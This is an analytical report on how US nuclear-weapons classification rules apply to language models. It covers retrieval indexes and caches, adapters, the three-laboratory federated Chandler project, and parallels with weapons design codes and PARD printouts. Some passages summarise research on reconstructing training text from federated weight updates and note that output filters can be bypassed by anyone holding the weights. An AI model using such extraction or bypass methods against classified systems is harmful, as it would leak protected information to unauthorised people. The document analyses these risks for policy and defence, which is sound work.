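Engineers sometimes change a model file without training the model. For example, they may quantize it, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs faster. Simple rounding adds no information from the archive, and the supplier could repeat it elsewhere and get the same file. But some methods choose the rounded values by running sample text through the model and minimizing the error on that text. If the sample is classified, it influences the new weights, perhaps only slightly. The laboratory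 could then no longer rely on a comparison with the supplier's original to show that the file contains no classified information.

An unchanged file of unclassified weights could in principle leave a classified machine, because it contains only what it contained on arrival. But the drive that holds it may also hold conversation logs, temporary files and the remains of deleted documents, and the laboratory must protect anything that potentially contains Restricted Data (RD). Staff would need to copy only the model file onto a clean drive and verify its hash on a separate, isolated machine, since a compromised computer could hide classified text in the file and then report a false match. They would rarely have a reason to do this, because OpenAI already has the original. When the laboratory stops using the model, destroying the installed copy would usually be simpler than returning it.

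Retrieval also creates a growing set of classified files. The search index holds passages from the archive and their embeddings. No one can read an embedding as text, but anyone with the same embedding program can compute the embedding of a guessed sentence and compare it with the stored ones. A close match suggests that the archive contains something similar. Terrier's automatic summaries are new classified documents if they restate classified facts. The logs of users' questions are classified too, because a question can reveal a secret, for example by naming a problem with a particular component.

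Caches are easier to overlook. As a model reads a prompt, it computes a set of numbers for each token and refers back to them when it writes the answer. Operators often keep these numbers so that the model does not have to process the same passage again. A model with 80 layers that keeps 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes each, needs:

80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 328 KB per token

Ten thousand tokens of retrieved text, about 40 KB as a plain file, would take up about 3.3 GB when cached. A cache that large may spill from temporary memory onto a drive, where it can remain after the session ends. If two users share a cache, it needs the same access checks as the documents.

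The Department of Energy's Order 452.8A applies to these leftovers even though it does not mention chatbots. It requires sites to keep multiple copies of nuclear weapon data to a minimum, but a retrieval system works by making copies. All Top Secret nuclear weapon data is "accountable", meaning the site must track it, so one Top Secret passage might require staff to track the index, cache and log that contain it. The order also requires a review for Sigma content whenever someone creates new nuclear weapon data. Read literally, this includes a saved chatbot answer, and a chatbot drawing on two million documents could generate answers far faster than reviewers could read them.

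### Need to know for specific information

Order 452.8A permits nuclear weapon data only on networks that check each person's clearance, any Sigma authorization, and need to know "for the specific information being accessed". Retrieval software can enforce the clearance requirement precisely. For example, the department's lower clearance, L, is enough for Secret Formerly Restricted Data, but Secret RD requires a Q clearance or a military equivalent. If an L-cleared employee asks about a weapon, the software can search the Secret Formerly Restricted Data and skip the Secret RD. It can apply the Sigma rules in the same way if the labels are correct.

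Need to know is harder because it depends on each person's task. Terrier's access groups approximate it by assuming that everyone in a group needs everything linked to that group. That may be reasonable when a team works on one component, but less so when one appendix of a long report covers a different subject. The laboratory could label individual passages instead of whole documents. This would match the order's wording better, but people or software would have many more labels to get right.

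A chatbot also weakens some practical limits on access. Ali says that researchers previously often needed a librarian to search the records by hand. This was slow, but the librarian could notice an odd request. A person with broad permissions can ask a chatbot hundreds of permitted questions in a day. The order does not limit how many documents one person may read, so the laboratory would have to look for unusual patterns in the logs, which is another reason to keep them.

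The order lets an employee open an unmodified older document with obsolete Sigma markings without a prior review. But before a site distributes older nuclear weapon data elsewhere in the nuclear weapons complex, it must review the document for Sigma 14, 15 and 20 content and update the markings. The first rule appears to cover a Los Alamos researcher who opens a 1960s report through Terrier. If Terrier's connection to Venado let researchers at Livermore or Sandia retrieve passages from the same report, that would look more like distribution. The order does not settle the point, and reviewing the whole collection in advance would be a large task.

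### Harmless documents that combine into a secret

An answer can need a higher classification than any of the documents it draws on, so a filter that checks only the documents can let it through. Suppose one unclassified purchasing record shows that a certain part comes from a certain factory, and an unclassified history of the factory shows that it only ever worked with one material. Together they reveal what the part is made of, which may be classified. Part 1045 calls this classification by association. It can happen with ordinary searches too, but a person has to find both documents and notice the connection, whereas a chatbot can retrieve both at once and state the conclusion.

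Reviewers cannot check every combination of documents beforehand, because two million documents form about 2 trillion pairs, not counting larger groups. Checking when the system answers a question is more practical. Twenty retrieved passages form only 190 pairs, and software could compare the passages and the draft answer with a classification guide. The software would still have to recognize a sensitive conclusion however the model expressed it, so it would miss some and block some harmless answers. Under Order 452.8A, the head of the Office of Nuclear Threat Science makes the final decision on whether information belongs in Sigma 20, the compartment for improvised devices, so software could at most refer such cases to that official.

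Follow-up questions make the problem worse. A chatbot usually includes the earlier conversation in each new prompt, so facts from the first answer can combine with passages retrieved for the tenth. A check of only the latest passages would miss such combinations.

A related problem is classification by compilation, in which the selection or arrangement of many harmless items can itself be classified. For example, a full table of test dates, purposes and results might be classified even if any single date is harmless. Terrier's index and knowledge graph are compilations of this sort, so they could need a higher classification than any document in them. A user could also create a compilation by asking the chatbot to list every instance of something.

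Combining sources may cause no difficulty if the sources and the answer are all Secret RD and the user has a Q clearance and works on that component. The risk is greatest when the answer falls into a Sigma compartment that the user isn't authorized for, or when someone copies an apparently unclassified answer to an unclassified system. A laboratory can reduce the second risk by treating every answer as classified at the level of the network until a trained person has reviewed it.

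### Adapters as separate classified files

If a laboratory does decide to train on classified text, an adapter keeps the result in a separate file. Take one grid of weights, *W*, with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and an adapter of rank 16. The adapter consists of a grid *B* with 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and a grid *A* with 16 rows and 8,192 columns:

numbers in *W* = 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864

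numbers in the adapter = (8,192 × 16) + (16 × 8,192) = 262,144

share = 262,144 ÷ 67,108,864 ≈ 0.39%

For a square grid, the share is twice the rank divided by the width, so doubling the rank doubles the size of the file. If engineers adapted two grids in each of a model's 80 layers, the adapter would have about 42 million numbers and take up 84 MB at 2 bytes each. A guard could store that file on a separate drive in a safe while the base model stayed unclassified.

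The adapter's small size does not rule out that it contains RD. At the 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter that Tan and colleagues measured in 2026, the 262,144 numbers for one grid could store between 66 and 111 KB, or roughly 20 to 33 pages of plain text. The whole 84 MB adapter could store 10 to 18 MB. These figures are extrapolated from a small model, and ordinary training would not fill the adapter with verbatim text.

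Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a full grid with 67 million entries, so merging the adapter into the base model can alter every number in *W*. Anyone with both the merged grid and the original can still recover the change, apart from small rounding errors, by subtracting one from the other. Many base models are public, so a laboratory should protect a merged model at least as strictly as its adapter.

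Engineers could try to enforce need to know by training a separate adapter for each compartment, but people often belong to several access groups. With 10 groups there are 1,023 combinations of one or more (2¹⁰ − 1), and training an adapter for each would be impractical. Engineers could instead load several adapters at once and add their effects, but separately trained adapters may interfere with each other, and each combination would need its own tests for accuracy and leaks.

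### Retrieval compared with training

| | Retrieval | Adapter | Training all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main classified files | Archive, index, caches and logs | Adapter file and training data | Entire model and training data |
| Unit of access control | Document or passage | Adapter | Whole model |
| Adding a report | Index it | Train the adapter further | Train the model further |
| Removing a report | Delete it and everything copied from it | Retrain the adapter without it | Return to an earlier model and retrain |
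| Changing the base model | Connect the new one | Train a new adapter | Repeat the training |

Retrieval is clearly better for access control, because the software can search a different set of documents for each user. Training one model on all the documents removes that option. Fortune (2026) raised the same problem for intelligence agencies, which let each analyst see only certain secrets. Giving every analyst an assistant trained on all the secrets would undermine that restriction.

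Deletion is also easier with retrieval. Besides removing the file, staff would need to find and delete the document's embeddings, its automatic summary, the facts it contributed to the knowledge graph, any cached passages and any saved answers that quoted it. A well-designed system can trace each of these to its source, but there is no such record of how one report affected trained weights. Retraining an adapter at least takes much less computing than retraining a whole model, and the laboratory can start again from a base model that it knows to be clean.

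Updating matters because companies replace their models often. With retrieval, the laboratory can connect a newer model to the same archive, and it has to recompute the embeddings only if it also changes the embedding program. An adapter works properly only with the base model it was trained on, so each replacement requires another round of classified training.

The evidence on quality is less clear. In tests by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning on hospital records made a model's diagnoses more accurate than they were before training, so training can help with specialized work. But a weapons laboratory needs to know whether the trained model would beat the original with the right records in its prompt, and Los Alamos's public accounts of Terrier include no accuracy figures to compare. Retrieval should do well when the answer is in a few passages and the user wants to check the source. It is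 less suited to questions that depend on patterns across thousands of reports, since only a limited amount of text fits in a prompt, and it fails when the search misses the relevant document.

A laboratory could use an adapter to teach the model the vocabulary and conventions of weapons reports, and retrieval to supply the facts. Medical experiments by Bossy and colleagues give this some support, since small adapters were nearly as accurate as large ones and reproduced far fewer records word for word. Tests by Tan and colleagues showed that an adapter could still store single figures, so it would need protection as classified matter. If engineers could teach the model the vocabulary from unclassified reports alone, they might avoid classified training, though the rule on compilation would still apply.

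The National Nuclear Security Administration nevertheless wants to train models on its classified datasets, partly because commercial models "often fall short" on its questions, as a Sandia researcher put it in Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. The researcher blames the models' lack of access to the laboratories' specialized data, but retrieval could also provide that data.

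## Training one model across three weapons laboratories: the Chandler project

Retrieval software needs access to the records, but Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore each keep data that the other two cannot easily use. The three laboratories have built a prototype that trains one language model across their sites by exchanging the model's weights instead of the documents. They call the model Chandler, after a city in Arizona that they treat as a symbolic midpoint between them.

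Sandia leads the project, and the NNSA funds it through its Advanced Simulation and Computing program. According to Sandia National Laboratories' project page, *ASC Federated Models*, the aim is to develop foundation models (large models that engineers can adapt to many jobs) for nuclear deterrence work at all three laboratories. The project's leaders hope to shorten weapon modernization cycles that now take more than a decade.

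*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026), a set of Sandia slides from August, explains why the team chose training. The energy department's data is not on the internet, so outside developers could not train their models on it. The laboratories also find it hard to share datasets with each other, which limits retrieval. But "the knowledge is useful", so Carlson wants to share the model without the data.

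The team began with Meta's Llama 3 models, at 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and later added Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model. The three laboratories can exchange trained weights under a memorandum of understanding among their executives for the computing program. According to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), the memorandum covers data management and procedures for transferring weights. Public descriptions of the memorandum do not mention how the laboratories would classify weights trained on secret text.

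### One round of federated averaging

Federated learning means training a single model on data that stays in several places. The three laboratories coordinate it with NVFlare, an open-source program from NVIDIA. All three start each round with identical weights. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own documents, using its own computers, then sends the changed weights to a server. The server averages the three sets and returns the result for the next round. NVIDIA's *Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* describes the same cycle, along with a version that exchanges only adapters, which are far smaller than the full weights.

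In the standard method, called federated averaging, the server gives more influence to participants with more data. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a study of privacy in this kind of training, notes that the server needs to know how many samples each participant used. For three laboratories the formula is:

new weight = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here *w* is the value of one weight after a laboratory's local training, and *n* is the amount of data that laboratory used. Suppose a weight starts the round at 0.50. Sandia trains on 150 million tokens and ends with 0.60, Los Alamos trains on 100 million and ends with 0.45, and Livermore trains on 50 million and ends with 0.48. (The figures are invented.) Sandia has half the data, Los Alamos a third and Livermore a sixth, so the server computes:

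(½ × 0.60) + (⅓ × 0.45) + (⅙ × 0.48) = 0.53

A plain average would give 0.51. The difference could matter for Chandler because, as Carlson notes, the laboratories' data is unevenly divided. Weighting by size favours the laboratory with the biggest archive, while a plain average gives each document in a small archive more influence. The server repeats the calculation for every weight in the model.

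The team also tried swarm learning, in which the laboratories send weights directly to each other and a randomly chosen laboratory averages them. Swarm learning needs more memory than some of their machines have available, so they use federated averaging for the larger models.

The slides put the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama at about 130 GB per copy and label them "float32", a format that uses 32 bits, or 4 bytes, for each number. The size and the label do not match:

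70 billion × 4 bytes = 280 GB

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

The 2-byte result is about 130 GB if a gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes, as it does in much computer software, so the slide's figure is consistent with 16-bit storage. If three laboratories each received and returned a full copy in each of eight rounds, they would transfer about 6.7 TB (8 × 3 × 2 × 140 GB) before any compression. If the training text were classified, each copy could be classified matter. So could the copies saved for restarting a failed run, and Carlson says failures become more likely as models grow.

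### Training times and test data

For its main test, the team used about 2 billion tokens of scientific papers posted to the arXiv website since January 2024. The Llama models' training data ends in December 2023, so the papers were largely new to them. Because the papers are public, the team could also train a model on the whole collection in one place and compare it with a federated model trained on the same collection split into three parts. Sandia's part had 709 million tokens.

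Carlson reports these times for two passes through the data:

| Model | All the papers at one site | Sandia's part only | Federated across three sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 38 hours | 12 hours | In progress |

The 70-billion-parameter model took less time to train than the 8-billion-parameter one because the team ran it on 64 processors instead of 4. If exchanging weights took no time, a federated run would last about as long as training on Sandia's part of the data alone. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the federated run lasted 13 hours longer. Transfers and averaging took some of that time, but Carlson says the federated times can also include waiting in the queue for a shared supercomputer, so the table is a poor measure of the method's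 overhead.

The slides do not give quality scores for the federated and single-site models, although the team chose the arXiv papers to compare those models. Carlson says only that performance improved when the team moved to more expensive methods, such as reinforcement learning with another language model as the judge. The slides also do not compare Chandler with an ordinary model that can search the same documents, so outsiders cannot tell how much the laboratories gain by training the knowledge into the model's weights.

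The team has a second dataset of "actual data from three labs". Sandia's initial contribution was about 150 million tokens, less than a tenth of the arXiv collection.

### Is there a model trained on Restricted Data?

No public account of Chandler reports that the laboratories trained it on classified data. Carlson calls the data "proprietary", and Sandia Lab News calls it "sensitive" and "not easily shareable". These terms could describe RD, but they could also describe unclassified engineering reports, export-controlled drawings or contractors' trade secrets. Sandia's project lead, Siva Rajamanickam, gave a talk in May 2026 called "Federated LLMs for Secure NNSA National Security Data", but Sandia Lab News' *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (2026) does not mention classified training.

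Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the office that funds Chandler, said in Sandia Lab News that the NNSA will need "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". He called federated training "a critical tool" for this. The word "retrain" suggests that he expects a series of classified models rather than one.

In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system, built with Amazon Web Services, for Secret Restricted Data. MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data* reports that the system will connect laboratories, plants and production sites and host the agency's first work for the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative, led by the Department of Energy, to link government supercomputers with AI. The cloud's other uses include product development, simulation and data analysis,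 and its authorization to process Restricted Data does not mean that anyone is training a language model on that data.

Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, described a more advanced use of AI in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (War on the Rocks, September 2026). Engineers gave specifications for a test vehicle to a licensed commercial model on isolated, classified computers, and the model produced thousands of candidate designs. Giving a model specifications does not change its weights. Williams also writes that Genesis will use the government's "unique classified datasets", but he does not link them to this model's training.

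The Defense Department has a similar plan to have companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models in accredited data centers, after a trial on unclassified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Until then, commercial language models on the department's classified systems had read secret material only to answer questions. In September 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the models on the department's GenAI.mil platform as "government-tuned". The phrase is weak evidence of classified training, because the platform was limited to unclassified work when *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) described it in April. The plan matters for nuclear secrecy because military files can contain Formerly Restricted Data, such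 as deployment locations. A model trained on such files would be a nuclear-trained model even if no weapons laboratory took part.

As of early October 2026, no government body appears to have publicly confirmed training a language model on RD. A laboratory could have done so and would have good reasons not to announce it.

### What the shared weights reveal

Sandia Lab News says the prototype proves that a shared model is possible "while protecting each laboratory's unique data". The data is protected in that no laboratory has to hand over its files, but each laboratory's text determines how its weights change, so the changes carry information about the text. *TIGER* (2026), a study of attacks on federated training, says the arrangement "does not guarantee privacy". Even a server that follows the rules could try to reconstruct training examples from the updates it receives.

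How much an update reveals depends partly on how much training it covers. If a participant takes a single plain training step, the change in the weights is the gradient multiplied by the step size, as *Federated Art Chase* shows, so the server can recover the gradient exactly. After many steps, the update mixes gradients from different batches of text, and the server never sees the weights in between. *NL-SME* (2025) presents a better way to reconstruct training images under these conditions, but it assumes that the attacker already knows what each image shows.

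Results for text are more worrying, though on a tiny scale. *SOMP* (2026) tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on film reviews. When participants made two passes through their data before sharing weights, reconstructions of the reviews scored 99.1 for matching words, where 100 is a perfect match. After ten passes, they still scored 95.3. Extra local training therefore gave little protection, but each batch contained only two to four reviews.

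Chandler's updates cover far more text. Its federated arXiv runs had eight rounds. If the team spread two passes through Sandia's 709 million tokens evenly over them, each update from Sandia reflected:

709 million × 2 ÷ 8 ≈ 177 million tokens

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) reports that DAGER, the strongest earlier method for reconstructing text, fails when the number of tokens behind an update approaches the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers representing each token inside the model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama has a width of 8,192, so an update from 177 million tokens is more than 20,000 times over the limit. The paper's own attack works beyond that limit and lets an ordinary participant, not just the server, reconstruct other participants' text from the combined update. Recovering Sandia's documents wholesale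 from a Chandler update still looks well out of reach, but that judgement rested on DAGER's limit, which the newer attack has already exceeded.

Averaging also hides less when there are only three participants. In the earlier example, Los Alamos knows the new average (0.53), its own result (0.45) and its share of the data (a third). It can therefore work out that the other two laboratories' results averaged 0.57:

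(0.53 − ⅓ × 0.45) ÷ ⅔ = 0.57

It cannot separate Sandia's 0.60 from Livermore's 0.48. With only two participants, each could calculate the other's weights exactly. The server receives each laboratory's weights directly, before averaging them, and Carlson's diagram appears to place the server at Sandia.

A curious colleague would find it easier to question the finished model than to attempt any of these attacks, because every laboratory receives the complete weights and can query the model as often as it likes. Bossy and colleagues found in their medical experiments that a federated model could memorize records that the participants had never exchanged. According to Sandia Lab News, future research is meant to ensure that the model will "not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it".

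That could be a sensible goal for trade secrets and other proprietary data. A company might object to a copy of its report but not to a model that learned general engineering lessons from it. The goal is partly self-defeating for RD, because the law protects facts in any wording. If Chandler learned a classified fact from a Los Alamos report and explained it correctly to someone at Livermore, Los Alamos would have shared classified information, even without sharing the report.

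### Merged compartments

The laboratories can often share classified facts lawfully, since all three have staff with Q clearances, but the recipient must also have a need to know and any Sigma authorization the fact requires. Suppose Sandia's training text included Sigma 15 material on use control, and Los Alamos's included Sigma 20 material on improvised devices. The averaged model could have learned from both, and every laboratory would receive it. A Livermore engineer with neither authorization might then get information from the model that came from files they are not allowed to open.

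Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, gave the same warning about the Pentagon's plan. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, he worried that if the whole department used one model, people could get information from it that they weren't cleared to see. He was less worried about secrets reaching the public, because the trained models would be separate military versions.

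Two former CIA analysts have the same worry about intelligence agencies. Emily Harding called the problem a Catch-22, because a model that has learned enough to be useful has learned too much. Brian Raymond told German that an analyst working on Iraq could ask such a model for the real names of agents in Asia. Raymond has a commercial interest in the alternative, retrieval systems, because his company prepares documents for them, but his example does not depend on that.

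One option is to train a separate model for each combination of compartments. This looks feasible for the Sigmas, because three compartments can combine in only eight ways, including none of them. Eight federated runs would take about nine days at 28 hours each, the time the 8-billion-parameter Llama needed. But separate models, like separate adapters, are impractical for enforcing need to know, because a laboratory has far too many combinations of tasks to train a model for each. Splitting the data also gives each model less to learn from and removes the connections between subjects that made a joint model attractive.

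Another reply is to put a filter between the model and its users to block answers a particular person should not see. A filter detailed enough to recognize Sigma 15 secrets in any wording would need Sigma 15 protection too. It would also control only people who use the model through the approved interface. In Chandler's design the laboratories exchange whole models, so the staff who run the training could load the weights without the filter.

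The most secure approach is to give access only to people authorized for everything in the training data. This would work if the laboratories chose the users before the documents. A team of forty people working on one warhead component could train a model on reports that all forty need, without merging compartments. The rule fails for a broad collection because even someone with all three Sigma authorizations has no need to know most of what three laboratories hold.

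These difficulties weaken Carlson's case against retrieval. If Los Alamos cannot send a report to Livermore because the files are in awkward formats or the two networks do not connect, engineers could fix that and let Livermore search the archive remotely, with each user's permissions checked at Los Alamos. If it cannot send the report because people at Livermore have no need to know its contents, they should not have a model that can reveal them either. The case for training is stronger for finding patterns across thousands of reports, which retrieval handles poorly. Even then, someone would have to decide whether a pattern was classified and who needed to know it.

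## How weapons design codes are classified, and whether weights are alike

The weapons laboratories had to decide how to classify software long before they had language models. Weapons physics codes are programs that simulate nuclear explosions, and designers have depended on them especially heavily since US explosive testing stopped in 1992. Like a trained model, a code is a file that turns a user's input into results that nobody has written down before. The Department of Energy's rules for codes, and for the huge printouts they once produced, are the closest precedents for classifying model weights.

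### The parts of a weapons code

A typical physics code divides an object into small cells and stores a few quantities for each one, such as density, temperature and pressure. It calculates how neighbouring cells affect each other over a tiny fraction of a second, updates the quantities, and repeats. Car makers simulate crashes in much the same way. A crash simulator's source code contains the equations of motion, and its material tables record how steel and glass behave under stress. A separate input file describes the shape of the car. To simulate a different car, an engineer replaces only the input file.

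Weapons codes have the same parts. The Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee copied files that are charted in *Nuclear Weapons Restricted Data Downloaded by Dr. Lee onto Portable Tapes*. The chart lists input files with "electronic blueprints" of warheads, data files on materials and past nuclear tests, and source codes. According to the chart, the department had classified all this information and never released it.

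In principle, some parts are more sensitive than others. Under the presumptions in Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations, many of the equations in a source code would be unclassified as basic science, while a detailed weapon design in an input file would be Restricted Data (RD). Material tables can contain both kinds of information. Most properties of uranium and plutonium at standard temperature and pressure are presumptively unclassified, but the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are presumptively RD if they are useful mainly for weapons work. Even where the equations are unclassified, source code can be sensitive, because a programmer's choice of which effects to include or ignore may reflect what designers learned from tests.

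Combining the parts can also change their classification. The Department of Energy's 1997 weaponization panel described a long-standing practice of leaving general knowledge unclassified but classifying its application to a specific weapon. Officials also generally classified information about whole systems as Secret and information about components as Confidential. An unclassified program from a supplier could therefore need protection as Secret RD once somebody loads a complete warhead design into it.

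Little is public about how the department applies these principles to particular codes. A separate panel reviewed weapon design, but the public version of its report, the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group's *Report of the Weapon Design Working Group* (1997), is only a title page and a notice that the contents are classified.

### LASNEX and MCNP

LASNEX is a Lawrence Livermore code for inertial confinement fusion, in which researchers compress a small fuel target, usually with lasers, until its atoms fuse. This work overlaps with weapons physics, and until 2011 the Department of Energy had a compartment, Sigma 11, for information from the field that revealed weapon data. Livermore nevertheless discussed the code in public early on. Zimmerman, Kershaw and colleagues (1977) prepared *The LASNEX Code for Inertial Confinement Fusion* for a conference in San Diego.

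*Cracking the Fusion Code(s)* (2025), an article in Livermore's magazine Science & Technology Review, describes LASNEX and a related code, HYDRA, as export-controlled. Export controls restrict the transfer of technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals, and they can apply to unclassified software.

The department has treated the output of LASNEX separately from the code itself. *Declassification Determination*, an undated decision by Moury, the department's associate under secretary for environment, health, safety and security, released all of the code's output for unclassified fusion targets, except data that other classification rules still covered. The decision was part of a wider release of fusion research and did not extend to the source code or material tables.

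The decision meant that nobody had to review each printout. If the target is unclassified, so are the results, unless another rule applies. This rule can work because a simulation calculates only what happens to the object in its input file. The department must also have judged that people could not use the results to work out anything classified in the code, or at least that the risk was acceptable.

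MCNP, short for Monte Carlo N-Particle, is a Los Alamos code with many more public users. It simulates many random paths of neutrons and other particles through matter and averages the results. Engineers use it for reactor design and radiation shielding, and medical physicists use it to calculate doses. Outside users can obtain it under licence, subject to export restrictions, and write input files for their own reactors or shields. The laboratory can distribute the program without distributing a weapon design because the two are in different files.

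An unclassified code can still help a weapons program. In 1989, GAO, the audit agency of Congress, examined the three weapons laboratories' controls on unclassified but sensitive information. It reported that classification protected the most sensitive weapons data, but that potentially sensitive nuclear information and technology with commercial uses had spread throughout the world. Export controls are meant for this kind of material, and a laboratory might need to apply them to a model even if reviewers found no RD in its weights.

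### The end of Sigma 18

Until August 2026, weapon design codes and complete weapon designs shared a compartment, Sigma 18. The Department of Energy's Order 452.8A, which abolished Sigma 18, defines it as information that would enable or significantly help another country or group to make a credible nuclear weapon based on a proven US one, without nuclear testing or with minimal research and development.

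The codes in Sigma 18 could model one, two or three dimensions. A one-dimensional code can treat an object as a perfect sphere and track only the distance from its centre, whereas a three-dimensional code can represent any shape. With 100 cells in each direction, a model has 100 cells in one dimension, 10,000 in two and 1 million in three. Codes were probably grouped with complete designs because a code lets its owner test design changes without exploding anything.

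Sigma 18 was the latest of many compartments to disappear. The 2011 version of the order had abolished ten, including Sigmas 1 and 2, which held the theory and complete designs of thermonuclear and fission weapons. *Nuclear Arms Data Get New Classification* (Pincus, 2001) reported that the energy and defense departments were starting a Sigma 16 category, apparently in response to the Lee case. Order 452.8A does not mention Sigma 16, so it is unclear whether Sigma 18 replaced it.

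Abolishing the compartment did not declassify its contents, which remain RD. A laboratory must still verify that recipients have the required clearance and need to know before sending them the material. Codes that reveal how a weapon works would also fit the definition of Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information. People without a Q clearance can see such information only if they have a final Top Secret clearance and separate briefings on RD and weapon design information.

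The order does not explain why Sigma 18 was ended, whether source code without an input file counts as weapon design information, or whether another control has replaced the compartment. The answers may be in classified guides. Sigma 20 would not be a natural replacement, since it covers improvised devices rather than the US stockpile.

Without Sigma 18, training a model on design records is easier because laboratories have half as many combinations of compartments to keep apart. Previously, a laboratory that trained a model on complete designs would have had to restrict the model to people with Sigma 18 access. It must now decide which Q-cleared employees need to know what the model has learned, which is less clear-cut. The order does not link the change to AI.

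### Protect As Restricted Data

The department had another rule, Protect As Restricted Data (PARD), for computer output that was too long to review. Suppose a two-dimensional simulation has 10,000 cells and prints ten quantities for each. At 600 numbers to a page, the output for one moment fills about 167 pages, and the output for 100 moments fills about 16,700. Most of the numbers may be harmless, but a few could reveal a classified dimension or yield.

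*Files in Question in Los Alamos Case Were Reclassified*, a *New York Times* article (Broad, 2000), quotes the definition of PARD in a 1995 Los Alamos security manual. PARD was a way of handling numerical output from classified computers that people could not readily recognize as classified or unclassified. The manual attributed this difficulty to the "high volume of output and the low density of potentially classified data". The label is older than the manual, since a Los Alamos analysis found PARD material among the files that Lee copied from 1993 onward. It is unclear when the department introduced the label, but the weapons complex once used it widely.

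PARD was a handling instruction, not a classification level. Broad reports that scientists could leave PARD printouts on their desks overnight and did not have to record destroying them, as they did with Secret documents. Los Alamos's computers used a nine-level scale, with PARD at level five and Secret RD at the top.

The Department of Energy's *Classified Information Systems Security Manual* (1999) gives the fullest public statement of the rules. A site needed permission from headquarters to use the label. Trained users could then apply it to their own output if the output contained a lot of data and only a limited amount of classified information that was hard to pick out. They had to mark every page, and only people with a Q clearance and a need to know could read the output. Printouts could come only from computers approved for the highest tier of confidentiality, which also covered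 Top Secret data and the most sensitive Secret RD.

The 1999 manual restricted PARD to paper. Information that would be PARD when printed was Secret RD while it was on a computer, disk or tape. This seems stricter than the earlier practice at Los Alamos, where computer files were ranked PARD. The department issued the manual in August 1999, after Los Alamos had fired Lee, but did not say in it whether his case prompted the restriction.

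The case showed how little anyone knew about what PARD files contained. Hoffman reported in *Lee Data Constraints Unclear* (*Albuquerque Journal*, 2000) that most, if not all, of the weapons data Lee copied had never been formally reviewed and classified. Investigators later evaluated the files and raised their classification. One federal official told Broad he was fairly confident that no expert would now rate the data below Secret RD. Lee's lawyers replied that anything critical was buried in a nearly indecipherable mass of harmless data.

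Two official accounts describe the same files differently. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report on suspected Chinese acquisition of US weapon secrets, states that the information was "not classified at the time", but the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Indictment* charged Lee with offences involving RD. The accounts differ largely because nobody had marked the files as Secret, but information that meets the Atomic Energy Act's definition can legally be RD without any marking.

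By then the department considered PARD antiquated and risky, according to a Los Alamos spokesman quoted by Broad. Robert Henson, a former weapons designer at the laboratory, told Broad that some of his own PARD papers had once blown out of an open window. He thought the label's aims of high secrecy and relative openness contradicted each other. The department ordered sites to stop using PARD permanently on 30 June 2002 and has since cancelled the 1999 manual.

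Part 1045 has no equivalent category. Output from a classified computer needs no further review if it is a properly marked working paper or a finished product that an authorized person has reviewed and marked. All other output needs a review. For instructions on the review, the regulation refers readers to its list of definitions, apparently by mistake. The main differences from PARD are:

| | PARD printouts under the 1999 manual | Unreviewed working papers today |
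|---|---|---|
| Who marks the output | A trained user at an approved site | The person who produces it |
| Protection | A locked cabinet or room in a secure area was enough | Highest level the contents might warrant |
| Deadline for review | None | 180 days after the last change |
| Before leaving the site | Classification review | Classification review, required even to leave the originating group |
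| Electronic files | Secret RD, without the PARD label | Same rules as paper |

### Comparing weights with a code

Weights resemble a weapons code in what they enable people to do. A code can calculate how a new design would behave, and a model trained on weapons reports can answer questions that no report addresses. The definition of the former Sigma 18 compartment is useful here because it dealt with the help that information would give a foreign weapons program. The director of the Office of Classification still considers that kind of help when deciding whether new information is RD. A laboratory could assess weights in the same way, by testing how much they improve a user's work on weapons problems, without first finding a particular classified sentence.

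Weapons design codes are more reliable than language models. Physicists can check a code's equations against theory and its results against measurements from past tests, whereas a language model may answer a design question fluently but incorrectly. Trained weights would therefore be a poor substitute for a design code, though they could help someone understand or use one.

Weights are also much harder to inspect than source code. In a million-line code, a specialist can find the line that reads a material table and follow what the program does with it. A reviewer cannot look up an individual fact in a model's weights this way. Compiled software, the version a computer runs, is also hard to read, but its owner normally has the source code. The nearest equivalent for a model is its training text and the program that trained it. Reviewers can read the text, but this does not show them which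 parts the model retained or what it can infer from them.

Classified and unclassified information is also harder to separate in weights than in a design code. Livermore can run LASNEX on an unclassified target, and a university can run MCNP without receiving a warhead design. Training on a weapons archive, however, mixes general physics, material properties and design details in the same weights. A prompt is somewhat like an input file, but it does not limit the model to the object it describes. Someone might ask about an unclassified fusion target and receive a fact that the model learned from a warhead report. It would therefore be unsafe to model a blanket release of answers to unclassified questions on the LASNEX decision.

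An adapter partly restores the separation, because engineers can remove it and get back the original base model. Part 1045 similarly recommends that authors put the classified portions of a document in an addendum so that they can release more of the rest. But an adapter's contents are harder to separate than those of an addendum or a material table, because it can mix harmless vocabulary, general engineering knowledge and classified figures, and nobody can remove the figures by deleting a few rows.

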